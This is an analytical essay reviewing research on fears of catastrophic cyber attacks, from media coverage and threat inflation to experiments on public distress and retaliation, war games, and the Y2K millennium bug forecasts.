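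Journalists also used the word "cyberterrorism" loosely. Conway found newspapers applying it to sending pornographic emails to minors, stealing credit card numbers, and causing $400 worth of damage with a computer. She thinks the threat would not have been credible without this broader use, because no act of cyberterrorism in the narrow sense had yet happened.

Jarvis, Macdonald and Whiting did the most detailed count, in *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse*. They searched coverage from January 2008 to June 2013 in 31 news outlets across seven countries for "cyberterrorism" and two variants, and found 535 items. They set aside those that mentioned the subject only in passing, then read the remaining 400 closely and sorted them by attitude. They classed an item as "concerned" if it clearly treated the threat as serious and included no other view.

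By that test, 67 per cent of the 400 articles (about 270) were concerned without qualification, and another 8 per cent were concerned with some scepticism. Only 2 per cent (about 8) were sceptical without qualification, and 1 per cent were sceptical with some concern. Another 7 per cent balanced the two sides, and 15 per cent offered no clear assessment.

Those figures probably overstate how one-sided journalists were. A reporter who thinks cyberterrorism is imaginary has little reason to write about it, so articles containing the word will come mostly from people who take it seriously. The paper also concedes that the sorting could not be made objective.

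An article counted as "concerned" did not necessarily predict a cyber catastrophe, either. The sample includes a story about a "cyber terror blitz" that had briefly shut down Twitter, and a Fox News column in which Judith Miller used a BlackBerry outage to welcome readers to "the world of cyber-terrorism vulnerability". The manufacturer blamed the outage on a failed switch. Both pieces move from real disruptions to something much worse, and so confuse frequent attacks with catastrophic ones, as Denning had tried to prevent.

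This sample gives some support to Lawson and Middleton's point about unnamed attackers, since only 219 of the 400 items described the cyberterrorists. The most common description was of skilled professionals (118 items), followed by hackers who lacked the skill or the wish to do serious damage (77). However, the items that didn't describe the attackers were calmer. Of these, 65 per cent were wholly or mostly concerned, compared with 84 per cent of those that did.

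A companion study, *Analogy and authority in cyberterrorism discourse*, quotes the political scientist Michael Stohl, who says that media reports of what officials consider possible don't necessarily separate the plausible threats from the others. This is a milder criticism than accusing the media of inventing the danger, and the counts support it better.

### Whether anybody believed it

Counting articles can't show whether readers believed them. Conway cites a 2003 survey which found that about half of Americans feared that terrorists would attack the computers behind banking, power, transport and water. But people might have got that idea from films, politicians, or a virus on their own machine. Conway admits that the media's influence is always difficult to demonstrate, but still concludes that the American media had clearly been "highly successful".

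The best evidence that people believed the warnings comes from the government. Marcus Sachs, who had worked in the White House's cyber security office, said in 2003 that federal officials were very shocked that the September 2001 attack had not come from cyberspace, because they had spent a lot of time preparing for a computer attack and not for a physical one. This is one man's recollection, two years later. If it is accurate, the people who gave the warnings also believed them most firmly, and that belief left them less prepared for a physical attack.

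A researcher also can't tell from the wording of a warning whether it was reasonable at the time, because a sound forecast and a foolish one may use the same words. To tell them apart, the researcher would need to know what the speaker knew, for example what the Pentagon had learned about the controls of the power grid in 1997, and much of that is secret. Jarvis and his colleagues say they are not trying to test whether the coverage was accurate, so their numbers can't show whether 67 per cent was too much concern or too little.

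### Making something a matter of survival

Most of this research draws on securitisation, a theory that a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School developed in the 1990s. They treat "security" as an act of speech, in which a speaker claims that the survival of something valuable, usually the state, is at stake and that the danger justifies breaking the normal rules. The act succeeds if the audience accepts the claim.

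A flaw in a water company's network, for instance, can be a job for the company's technicians. It becomes a political issue when legislators argue about whether to fine companies with poor security. It becomes securitised when a government persuades people that an enemy could use the flaw to poison a city, and that officials must be allowed to monitor the company's traffic without the usual warrant.

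In 1998 the founders of the Copenhagen School considered the Pentagon's warnings about hackers and decided that cyber security did not need its own category, because the warnings did not affect other security issues. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Hansen and Nissenbaum thought this judgement was out of date. They pointed to Clinton's commission on infrastructure, a national strategy under Bush and a NATO-backed defence centre in Estonia, and set out to describe what was distinctive about how people talked about cyber threats.

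The most striking peculiarity of these warnings is what Hansen and Nissenbaum call hypersecuritisation. In the typical scenario, a damaged network brings down finance, public services and the armed forces almost at once, and nothing like it has ever happened. Unlike people who warned about nuclear war, who could point to Hiroshima, those who warned about cyber war had to borrow a precedent, such as Pearl Harbor. This makes them easy to accuse of exaggeration, but they are also risky to ignore, because the disaster they imagine is so large and nobody can prove that it could not happen. An earlier definition of hypersecuritisation included exaggeration, but Hansen and Nissenbaum removed that part because anyone who calls a threat exaggerated assumes they know its real size.

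Ordinary experience makes the scenarios easier to believe. Someone whose credit card has been misused online will more readily believe that Russians could loot a bank. The technical difficulty of the subject has the same effect, because most voters and politicians can't check what computer experts tell them and can mistake a political choice for an engineering one. Not all of these experts were officials or contractors. In 1991, the year Schwartau testified, a board of American computer scientists warned that terrorists might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Eleven years later the same board complained that security practice had changed little.

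In the spring of 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of a park in Tallinn, which angered many ethnic Russians. Floods of junk traffic then knocked out the websites of the president, parliament, several news outlets and the two largest banks. The New York Times called it the first real war in cyberspace, and an Estonian official described it as a kind of terrorism. But nobody could trace the traffic to the Russian state, the attackers did not touch the power supply, and nobody died. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ridiculed the idea that Estonia had been brought to its knees. NATO sent experts and later backed the new defence centre, but it did not treat the episode as an armed attack that would oblige its members to defend Estonia.

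The theory explains Estonia well but fits the United States less well. Under the theory, a successful securitisation gets people to accept measures that break the normal rules. Washington's public response was mostly commissions, strategies, larger budgets and standards that companies could ignore. If setting up a commission were enough, almost anything on a government's agenda would count as securitised. Some of the response was secret, and that part may have been more drastic.

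Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a political scientist who published a book on cyber security in 2008, combined securitisation with two more modest ideas, framing and agenda-setting. Framing means making some aspects of a problem prominent, and agenda-setting is how a problem gets onto the government's list. These ideas suit the American case better than securitisation does, because cyber attack stayed on that list for decades without much suspension of normal politics. Dunn Cavelty was sceptical about the threat. In an article from the same year, which Jarvis and colleagues quote, she wrote that the menacing scenarios "have remained just that – scenarios". George Smith had used almost the same words in Issues in Science and Technology ten years earlier.

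### Who gains from a warning

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, offer a simpler explanation, that people repeat the warnings because they benefit from doing so. They borrow the term "threat inflation" from political science, where it means an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. They compare the cyber warnings to the case for invading Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration spoke of "weapons of mass destruction", which lumped nuclear weapons together with chemical and biological ones. Chemical weapons were more likely but far less destructive, and the shared label made the nuclear danger seem more plausible.

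The press then made weak evidence look stronger. Officials anonymously told the New York Times that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and Judith Miller (who later wrote the BlackBerry column) and a colleague reported it on the front page. Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the Times on television. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets.

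Brito and Watkins see the same habits in a widely cited December 2008 report by a commission that CSIS convened. The report said that America was losing a battle in cyberspace. As evidence, it listed cases of spying and noted that outsiders probed the Defense Department's computers "hundreds of thousands of times each day". But a probe is like trying a doorknob, and even a very unskilled hacker can do it. Like the Pentagon's figure of 250,000 attacks in the 1990s, this number is weak support for a claim about a national crisis because it only shows that probes are frequent.

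Brito and Watkins describe a "cyber-industrial complex" of companies that sell security to the government and may also drum up demand for it. Agencies, members of Congress and journalists have their own reasons to play up the danger. Reason's *OMG! Cyber War! Cyber War! We're Doomed! (Or Not.)* summarises a later article by the pair with an old joke from economics, in which Baptists and bootleggers both support a ban on selling alcohol, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because it is good for business. The joke is a better description than a conspiracy would be, because it allows for sincere believers.

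The records of the 1980s and 1990s contain no official who warned of the threat in public and dismissed it in private, but Lewis seems to have met somebody who did. According to Hot Air's *Is all the talk about cyberwarfare just hype?* (2013), which reproduces a news report, Lewis told "one of the leading hypers" of the threat that he must know it wasn't going to be Pearl Harbor. The man agreed, but said he wanted people to pay attention and nobody was doing anything. The story is second-hand and the man is anonymous. If it is true, he exaggerated deliberately, though to get something done rather than to make money. Lewis had directed the CSIS commission whose report Brito and Watkins attacked, so alarmists and sceptics were not two clearly separate groups.

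Jeremy Epstein, a security specialist, answered Brito and Watkins in Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*. He reluctantly agreed that contractors had flocked to the subject for the money, but said that researchers had been discussing the same weaknesses long before, and that a problem can be real even if someone wants to profit from it. He added that if strangers rattle your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. He also thought it unfair to demand public numbers before acting, since nobody insists on an accurate count of foreign spies before funding the CIA.

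Epstein is right about the logic. Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute generally hostile to new regulation, and their article opposes new regulation, but that doesn't refute their argument either.

A speaker's interest does affect how strong a warning is as evidence, however. Suppose a company that sells security software would issue a warning 95 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should then raise the odds that the danger is real by a factor of only 1.06 (0.95 divided by 0.90). The warning may still be true, but the listener needs other evidence to find out, and may have no way to get it if that evidence is secret.

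Epstein does offer independent evidence. He cites the accidental blackout of 2003 in the north-eastern United States and argues that an enemy could cause deliberately whatever can happen by accident. This is a good reason to think that a serious blackout is possible, but a weaker reason to fear a cyber catastrophe, because the country recovered from the 2003 blackout and an attacker who wanted something much worse would have to cause many such failures at once.

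Stewart Baker, a former senior NSA official, gave another common defence in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*. He said that if we judge adversaries by what they can do rather than what they intend, anyone very good at cyber espionage can cause something that will feel like a cyber Pearl Harbor. Military planners often reason this way, and it makes sense for deciding what to defend, but forecasters also have to consider intent.

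### Clapper's revision and the 2016 election

In February 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that he did not expect a "cyber Armageddon" that would disable the country's whole infrastructure. He expected a continuing series of low-to-moderate attacks whose damage would add up. Intelligence agencies gain money and influence from frightening threats, so his forecast deserves some extra weight because it went against their interest.

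Clapper said much the same in September, after Chinese hackers had copied a huge number of personnel records from the government's Office of Personnel Management. *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (Lawson and Valeriano, 2020) recounts that he called this espionage, not an attack, while many commentators were calling it the cyber Pearl Harbor. But he had revised his view only partly, since his February testimony still listed cyber threats first among the dangers to the country, ahead of terrorism.

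Clapper was also late. Smith had made the sceptical case in 1998, and Lewis was making it in the following decade, when, according to OODA Loop, he told a security conference that he had first seen the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995 and that there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since then without any big headlines about cyberterrorism. Part of the delay may come from how governments assign blame, because officials are remembered for dismissing a danger that then arrives but usually aren't blamed for warning of one that doesn't.

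In 2016 Russia interfered in the American presidential election by stealing and publishing Democrats' emails and spreading propaganda on social media. It did not need to damage any infrastructure. In July 2019 Lawson and Middleton argued in C4ISRNET, a news site about military technology, that constant worry about doomsday had made it harder for the United States to see the threats it actually faced. They quoted Lewis, who said the country had built a "cyber Maginot Line" by concentrating on infrastructure, a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

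This argument has some merit and echoes what Sachs said about 2001, but it is hard to show that fear of one kind of attack caused the failure to see another. A government can watch power stations and political parties at the same time, and Lawson and Middleton don't point to a decision that would have gone differently without the Pearl Harbor image. Clapper's alternative was no better as a forecast of 2016. He expected spying and a steady run of modest attacks, but the spies' later use of the emails was what mattered in the election. The episode shows that a computer intrusion can have serious political effects without being a catastrophe.

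### After 2016

The revision reached official military doctrine in September 2023, when the Pentagon published a summary of its new cyber strategy. The Pentagon said that cyber weapons do little to deter an enemy if the military holds them in reserve or uses them alone, and work best in combination with other kinds of power. Emerson Brooking and Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks that month, called this outlook "cyber realism". Although it was far from Clarke's fifteen-minute collapse, most of the change concerned what America's own weapons could achieve. In the same document, the Pentagon said that in a war China would probably launch destructive computer attacks on the American homeland to slow mobilisation and cause chaos.

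Meanwhile, people kept using the image of a cyber Pearl Harbor despite its critics. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017) included a chapter called "Why a Digital Pearl Harbor Makes Sense . . . and Is Possible". Panetta was still giving his warning in 2019. In December 2020 investigators were uncovering a Russian spying operation that had got into government departments through software made by SolarWinds. Some commentators declared that the cyber Pearl Harbor had arrived, and Senator Richard Durbin called the operation virtually a declaration of war. That same month Sidney Powell, who had been one of Donald Trump's lawyers, used "cyber Pearl Harbor" to describe an attack on voting machines that never took place. Lawson and Valeriano objected that a real cyber Pearl Harbor would, by definition, be unmistakable.

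These later uses applied the name of a disaster to spying and even to a fiction, which was far from the meaning that Lawson and Middleton found had been stable before 2016. In March 2021 Jan Kallberg of the US Army Cyber Institute proposed dropping the image in an essay called *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor*, although the editors who introduced it stressed that a damaging attack could still come as a surprise.

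British officials have lately sounded more alarmed. In November 2024 Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, told a NATO conference in London that Russia could turn off the lights for millions of people with a cyber attack. The next month Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said people were widely underestimating the risk to the country. In October 2025 the centre reported dealing with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August, up from 89 the year before.

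The count measures how often incidents happen, and it is much better evidence of that than the Pentagon's figure of 250,000 because it records incidents that somebody handled. McFadden's claim is about what Russia can do. It may well be true, but like most of the older warnings, it gave no date or probability.

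## What experiments show about fear of cyber attacks

Counting speeches and articles shows who repeated the warnings. To learn how the warnings affect people, psychologists and political scientists have shown participants invented attacks, or put them through an invented crisis, and recorded their reactions. Invented cyber attacks upset people, sometimes about as much as invented bombings, but don't reliably make them want to retaliate. A frightening story that comes without advice may not lead people to do anything.

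### Fear and what to do about it

The usual theory of fear appeals comes from research on health campaigns. A fear appeal, such as a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet, is a message meant to change people's opinions or behaviour by showing them a threat. In the version of the theory that the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1994, a fear appeal succeeds only if people believe that the harm is serious, that it could happen to them, that the recommended action works, and that they can take it. People who believe all of this try to control the danger, for example by quitting smoking. People who feel threatened but see no way out try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, dismissing the message or giving up.

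An email can warn staff that criminals could empty their bank accounts and also tell them how to reduce the risk, by checking the sender's address before clicking. A television drama about national collapse usually gives no such advice.

In 2016 Sean Lawson and his colleagues applied the theory to *American Blackout*, a documentary-style drama that the National Geographic Channel broadcast in October 2013. In the film, a cyber attack cuts off the country's electricity for ten days. Looting and riots break out by the third day, and the president admits that the government can't keep society functioning. A family that had prepared for doomsday is in an armed standoff over its supplies when the power suddenly returns. The researchers collected 16,501 tweets with the programme's hashtag from the night of the broadcast and the following twelve hours, and two people classified a random tenth of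 them.

Of those 1,649 tweets, 36 per cent suggested that the writer felt at risk and 26 per cent that the threat was severe. Only 20 per cent mentioned any response, and none mentioned anything an individual could do to prevent such an attack. About 16 per cent were fatalistic or expressed a wish not to think about it. Roughly three-quarters of these tweets suggested that the writer felt at risk, compared with 29 per cent of the others, as Witte's theory predicts.

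The study had no comparison group that watched something else, so it was not an experiment. Seventy per cent of the tweets repeated other people's tweets, so one popular joke could count many times, and the statistical tests treated every copy as independent. Tweets in 2013 were limited to 140 characters, so a writer might have left out severity even if convinced of it. Lawson and his colleagues concluded that doom stories can be counterproductive because audiences may disbelieve them, despair, or passively accept whatever the government does. Almost any reaction would fit one of those descriptions, so the tweets could hardly have contradicted the conclusion.

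Experiments with more practical messages have had better results. In *Persuading end users to act cautiously online*, Jansen and van Schaik (2017) gave people a strong fear message about phishing (emails that trick people into revealing passwords), a weak one or none. They concluded that fear combined with advice can strengthen people's intentions to behave safely. In pooled results from 127 articles on fear appeals of all kinds, covering about 27,000 people, attitudes, intentions and behaviour improved by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightening people generally backfires.

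The evidence specific to computer security is less settled. Renaud and Dupuis reviewed the wider research to draw up guidelines in *Cyber security fear appeals*. They found disagreement about whether fear appeals help at all, and experimental designs that varied widely. Intentions are also a weak measure of behavior, since someone can intend to check every sender and still click on a bad link.

The cyber-doom story is probably a poor way to get ordinary people to protect themselves, but most of the officials who told it wanted budgets and laws. The theory does fit their clearest success, when Mike McConnell frightened George W. Bush in the Oval Office, because Bush could do a great deal about the problem.

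### Bombers, probes and 64 experts

Reid tried to explain why people fear cyber attacks, which by his account had never killed anybody. He argues that victims assume the worst because they can't tell whether an intruder is gathering information to protect its own network or preparing sabotage.

He finds the same pattern in early aviation. Before aircraft could carry useful bombs, enthusiasts talked of destroying large cities in minutes. Bombers could also be used for either defense or attack. In the 1930s Curtis LeMay wanted bombers to defend the American coast, and a few years later he was using them against Japan.

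This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the analysis of air power ends in 1939. By 1945 air raids had destroyed much of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo. Early fears of mass killing from the air went beyond the evidence available at the time but proved correct. If computer attacks developed in the same way, their mild record so far would be a poor guide to the next few decades. But air power did eventually become a terrible weapon, and a comparison with a feared weapon that never did would suggest the opposite.

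For his experiment, Reid recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. He kept 987 of them after removing those who didn't finish or who answered implausibly fast. They were younger and further to the left than the country as a whole. He also individually approached 64 people who worked in or with the US government and knew more than most about cyber operations. Some were specialists in the military's cyber forces, and others were academics or officers who had learned about the subject mainly from briefings.

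Each person was asked how best to strengthen American defences in one domain, either cyber, air, land or sea. In the cyber version, 34 per cent of the public chose offensive probing of the enemy, compared with 6 to 9 per cent in the other versions. Support for such a probe averaged 5.61 out of 10 when its purpose was general intelligence and 6.08 when it would help American cyber defence, a small but reliable difference. Stating the purpose had larger effects when people were then asked to label an intrusion as offensive or defensive.

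| Question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| American intrusion for general intelligence: share calling it offensive | 61% | 65% |
| American intrusion to improve American cyber defence: share calling it offensive | 39% | 31% |
| Foreign intrusion to improve that country's own cyber defence: share calling it offensive | 44% | 83% |
| Share preferring an offensive American strategy for the next decade | 38.5% | 62.5% |
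| Preferred American balance, from 0 (all defence) to 10 (all offence) | 4.26 | 5.65 |

The public and the experts agreed about American operations but not about foreign ones. Most of the public accepted a defensive purpose even when the intruder was foreign, while the experts accepted one only when the intruder was American. The experts were also more in favor of attacking, although Reid had expected the public to prefer the offensive strategy too.

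He thought the expert groups were too small for tests of statistical significance. That seems too cautious for the question about strategy, which all 64 experts answered. Their answers differ from the public's by nearly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. How he chose the experts is a bigger problem, since people who work with the American military may favour offence either because of what they know or because of where they work.

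A more serious gap is that the experiment hardly measured fear. It showed that the labels people give an intrusion depend on the intruder's purpose and nationality. It did not show that people who struggle to label an intrusion become more afraid, and the theory depends on that. The question that came closest to measuring fear was which of three countries was least threatening, and most people chose the one that spent nine-tenths of its cyber budget on defence, as almost any theory would predict.

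The dissertation also cites opinion polls as evidence that fear is out of proportion to harm, but the poll question is about misfortunes that might happen to the respondent personally, such as identity theft, burglary and a stolen car. In October 2018, 71 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they worried about computer hackers, and 24 per cent that they worried about terrorism. Among the 64 experts, the figures were 73 and 14 per cent. Somebody who worries more about hackers than about terrorists is right about which is more likely to affect them, and their answer doesn't show whether they expect a cyber catastrophe.

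### Stress after an invented attack

Researchers at the University of Haifa had been running survey experiments on cyber conflict for years, though Reid knew of no earlier ones. In *Cyberterrorism*, Gross, Canetti and Vashdi describe three studies from 2013 to 2016, with 1,124, 909 and 592 participants. They showed participants video clips of simulated cyberterrorism, with deaths in some versions and none in others, and measured their mood and political attitudes. They found that participants felt stress, anxiety and insecurity, much as people do after conventional terrorism. Their 2016 paper, *The psychological effects of cyber terrorism*, adds that the reaction depends on who the attackers and victims are.

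Watching a video clip is milder than being attacked, so members of the group also staged an attack. According to ISRAEL21c, a news site, dozens of people were filling in a questionnaire when the hacker group Anonymous appeared to break into the computer in front of them. They didn't know that the researchers were behind it. The researchers took saliva samples to measure cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress. In *Cortisol and Personal Insecurity Jump in the Wake of Cyberattacks*, Canetti, Gross and colleagues report that people in the attack group were more likely to express a sense of threat than those in a control group, and that cortisol was the link between the attack and that feeling.

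A later study by some of the same researchers, *A cyberterrorism effect* (2020), did not reproduce that result. It examined reactions to attacks on critical infrastructure. People again reported stress, and also anger, whether or not the attack killed anyone, but their cortisol was the same in every condition. The two studies used different kinds of attack, so a hacked computer may affect the body in a way that watching distant events does not. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, the researchers' own summary in Political Violence at a Glance, says that cyber attacks produce physiological stress equivalent to that of terrorist attacks that kill scores of people. If cortisol was also the same in the group that saw no attack, "equivalent" could mean only that neither kind of attack raised it.

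The finding on self-reported distress is better supported because it appeared in several studies. In *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation* (2023), Shandler, Gross and Canetti pooled the group's experiments and proposed judging the gravity of cyber attacks by the distress they cause as well as by physical destruction. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it can't correct for the fact that all the experiments tell people clearly that an attack has happened. A real victim may see only a website that won't load, and may learn weeks later, or never, that somebody was responsible.

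These reactions may still matter politically. *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (Snider, Shandler and Zandani, 2021) tested whether exposure to attacks makes people accept security policies that limit their privacy. The effect depended on the kind of attack and on how threatening people thought it was. This fits the idea behind securitisation, that people who feel threatened can be persuaded to accept unusual measures, better than it fits the claim that any cyber attack makes people give up their freedoms.

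### Whether people want to hit back

In an experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that people were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects. According to Schneider's 2018 slides for NSI, a research company, each person read one of nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The versions varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effect (economic damage or deaths, for example).

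Good Authority, a political science site, offers some possible reasons. Nobody had yet seen a cyber attack kill thousands, so people may not be able to imagine how they would feel. The attacker is also harder to identify than after an air strike, and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days after the attack. The Washington Post reports another reason from a survey of about 1,000 people. Many were reluctant to retaliate even by computer, often because they feared that the United States would suffer more in a long exchange, since it depends more on the internet than its adversaries do.

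Later experiments support the explanation about identifying the attacker. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. In a typical pair, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies might be 70 per cent certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40 per cent certain that Britain was responsible for the other. Respondents were less supportive of retaliation when the agencies were less certain, but the size of the drop depended on which country was suspected. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that when an attacker can deny involvement, retaliation becomes more likely but milder.

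Researchers disagree about how much the scale of a cyber attack affects public support for retaliation. *Responding to uncertainty* reports an experiment that varied the weapon, the damage, the certainty about the attacker and how soon that certainty came. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and depended most on how covert the attack was. But Leal and Musgrave found that people wanted harsher retaliation as the harm increased, and that they treated billions of dollars of damage much like several deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part ii* (2022). Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American casualties sharply increased support for air strikes. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, by Shandler, Gross and colleagues, reports an experiment in several countries in which deadly attacks also increased the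 desire for military retaliation.

Most of the evidence therefore suggests that deaths increase public support for retaliation. The exception may partly reflect a ceiling effect, because a worse attack can't raise support much if nearly everyone already supports retaliation. The public's restraint is clearest for the kinds of attack that have happened, so it is a poor guide to what Americans would demand after a cyber Pearl Harbor, which, as Panetta used the term, would kill many people.

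People also worry less about cyber weapons when their own side uses them. In an experiment that randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the effectiveness of a military strike, respondents preferred cyber attacks to conventional strikes, and preferred them by a wider margin to chemical, biological or nuclear ones. They often chose a weapon they favoured over one that would have worked better or killed fewer people. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026), a study of the price leaders pay at home when they back down from a threat, concludes that public enthusiasm for cyber power gives leaders more flexibility in a crisis. This is the optimistic half of the attitude Reid described. People can dread cyber attacks on their own country and still see the attacks it carries out as a clean alternative to bombs.

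### War games

Survey respondents decide alone in a few minutes, whereas war games last longer and require players to argue with colleagues and deal with an opponent who reacts. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes games in which players taking China's side tended to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby diplomatically rather than launch offensive cyber operations. The researchers then put the problem to 800 people on Mechanical Turk. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred to escalate offensively.

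Schneider analysed war games played by American officials and found that the players were similarly reluctant to answer a cyber attack with force. In her slides for NSI, she adds that the games provided no evidence that cyber operations work as signals. Players had trouble connecting an action with its effect, and a threat that takes little effort to make is easy to ignore.

Some analysts go further and say that cyber operations calm a crisis by giving leaders an option short of war. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, examines this claim as made in a 2019 brief from the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The games support the claim only moderately, because a player who chooses a cyber operation may have wanted to avoid war anyway. The choice would then reflect the player's restraint rather than cause it.

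The largest game in this literature suggests that overconfidence in cyber weapons may be more dangerous than fear of cyber attack. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players managed a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, and some learned that they could exploit one in the enemy's system. Players who feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who trusted their cyber weapon too much planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

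Players in a war game don't risk dying or losing an election. Results also depend on the method. In a study of low-yield nuclear weapons that used both a survey and an online war game, the survey suggested that these weapons made escalation more likely, but the effect was weaker in the game. The 18 per cent who wanted to escalate offensively in the Mechanical Turk survey might have behaved differently if they had faced an opponent in person.

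### A few minutes and thirty years

All these experiments measure how people respond to a story during or soon after a session, but the fear of cyber catastrophe has lasted since the early 1990s. The fear caused by a video clip may fade within hours. To learn why the wider fear of cyber catastrophe persists, researchers would need to question the same people for years and track which warnings they heard and which attacks they experienced.

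There are some hints that public concern about cyber attacks doesn't change much with events. In Gallup's polling, 71 per cent of Americans worried about hackers in October 2018, close to the historical average of 69 per cent. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites work by Kostyuk and Wayne, who found that individual concern about cyber security was low and resistant to change. The two findings differ on the level of concern, probably because the questions were different, but both are consistent with stable opinion. If so, neither a quiet year nor another speech about a cyber Pearl Harbor does much to change how worried people are. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people with little experience of cyber operations fall back on what they already believed about them.

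In the invented stories, as in the exercises that RAND ran in the 1990s, the attack works by assumption. Participants can say how upset they are or whom they would bomb, but usually not that they doubt the premise. The experiments therefore show what follows if people believe in an attack, but provide much less evidence about how people came to believe in one.

The fear may have lasted mainly because of officials, in which case experts' reactions matter more than the public's. The 64 experts' answers suggest how this could have happened. If specialists treat every foreign intrusion as an attack, even when they know its purpose was defensive, they will see ordinary spying as new evidence of danger every year. This would help explain why people treated Moonlight Maze and the SolarWinds operation as acts of war. But only 18 of the experts answered the question about a foreign intrusion with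 a defensive purpose, so for now this explanation is based on the answers of about fifteen people.

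## Dated predictions compared with what happened

Richard Clarke and Leon Panetta gave no dates for the disasters they warned of, so nobody can judge those warnings right or wrong. Other forecasters named a date or a period, and most of those deadlines have passed. The millennium bug, or Y2K, is the best case to start with because its deadline was exact to the second and some countries prepared for it far more than others. We can therefore compare what happened in countries that prepared more and less, which we can't do for most of the other warnings.

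The Y2K bug involved no attacker, but people feared that on 1 January 2000 it would lead to much the same outcome as a cyber-doom scenario. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that software errors were familiar, but this one might make a great many systems fail at the same time. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on Y2K, so he knew the subject well and had a stake in whether the work was worth doing.

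### The millennium bug

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers recorded years with two digits. A program that subtracted the year of birth from the current year would calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 39 in 1999 (99 minus 60), but as minus 60 in 2000 (0 minus 60). Expiry dates could go wrong in the same way. Thomas repeats a story that Marks & Spencer's stock system once rejected a delivery of tinned meat because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

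Programs that calculated future dates could fail before 2000. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. The bank's 180-day deposits would fail first, 180 days before the millennium, followed by its 90-day deposits and finally its ordinary current accounts. Anderson's boss pointed this out to senior management, got a furious reply and resigned. The bank later spent a fortune on the problem.

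Faults like these in financial software were real, and few people disputed them. The most frightening forecasts depended on embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps, medical equipment and power stations. There were far too many to check, and a date fault in one could wreck machinery. At one aluminium plant, the control program subtracted the number of days so far that year from 366. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the result was zero. The program accepted only positive numbers, so it shut the plant down and damaged equipment. This was a leap-year mistake, unrelated to two-digit years. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it and switched to manual control in time.

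Estimates of how common such faults were fell sharply as people tested more equipment. A British government report, cited by Thomas, put the failure rate at about 5 per cent of all embedded systems and 50 to 80 per cent of the more sophisticated ones. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault, or 0.4 per cent of the total. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that projections from late 1998 and early 1999 had 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips failing, while tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. Before the deadline arrived, this drop by a factor of at least 2,000 had removed most of the technical basis for expecting a catastrophe.

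### What people expected

In 1997 the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the odds of a recession at 40 per cent, and in January 1998 he said he would probably go to 60 if the government's next progress report was no better. In July 1998 Anderson told a seminar at Cambridge that there was a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut lasting more than two days, and a 15 per cent chance of lesser but still significant disruption. He gave 60 per cent to indirect disruption from business failures abroad and 20 per cent to no measurable damage, which he described as quite possible, "but don't bet on it".

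What happened was roughly the outcome Anderson had told people not to bet on. A standard way to score such a forecast is to take the gap between each probability and the result (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), square the gaps and add them up, so that a lower score is better. Anderson's forecast scores 1.03, while giving each outcome 25 per cent would have scored 0.75. But one event is very little to judge a forecaster on, and Anderson's work on a Cambridge committee was more useful than a good guess. The committee surveyed more than 150 of the university's departments, institutes and colleges. Three weeks before the deadline, he reported that none of the bugs they had found would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everybody had ignored them until January. In 1996 he had been worried enough that the millennium bug was one reason he bought a secluded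 house with a well and a wood-fired stove.

The public was calm by then. In a poll of 21 countries and territories, Ipsos (1999) found that 8 per cent of people with an opinion expected serious, widespread disruption. The figure was 25 per cent in Turkey, 4 per cent in Britain and 2 per cent in the United States.

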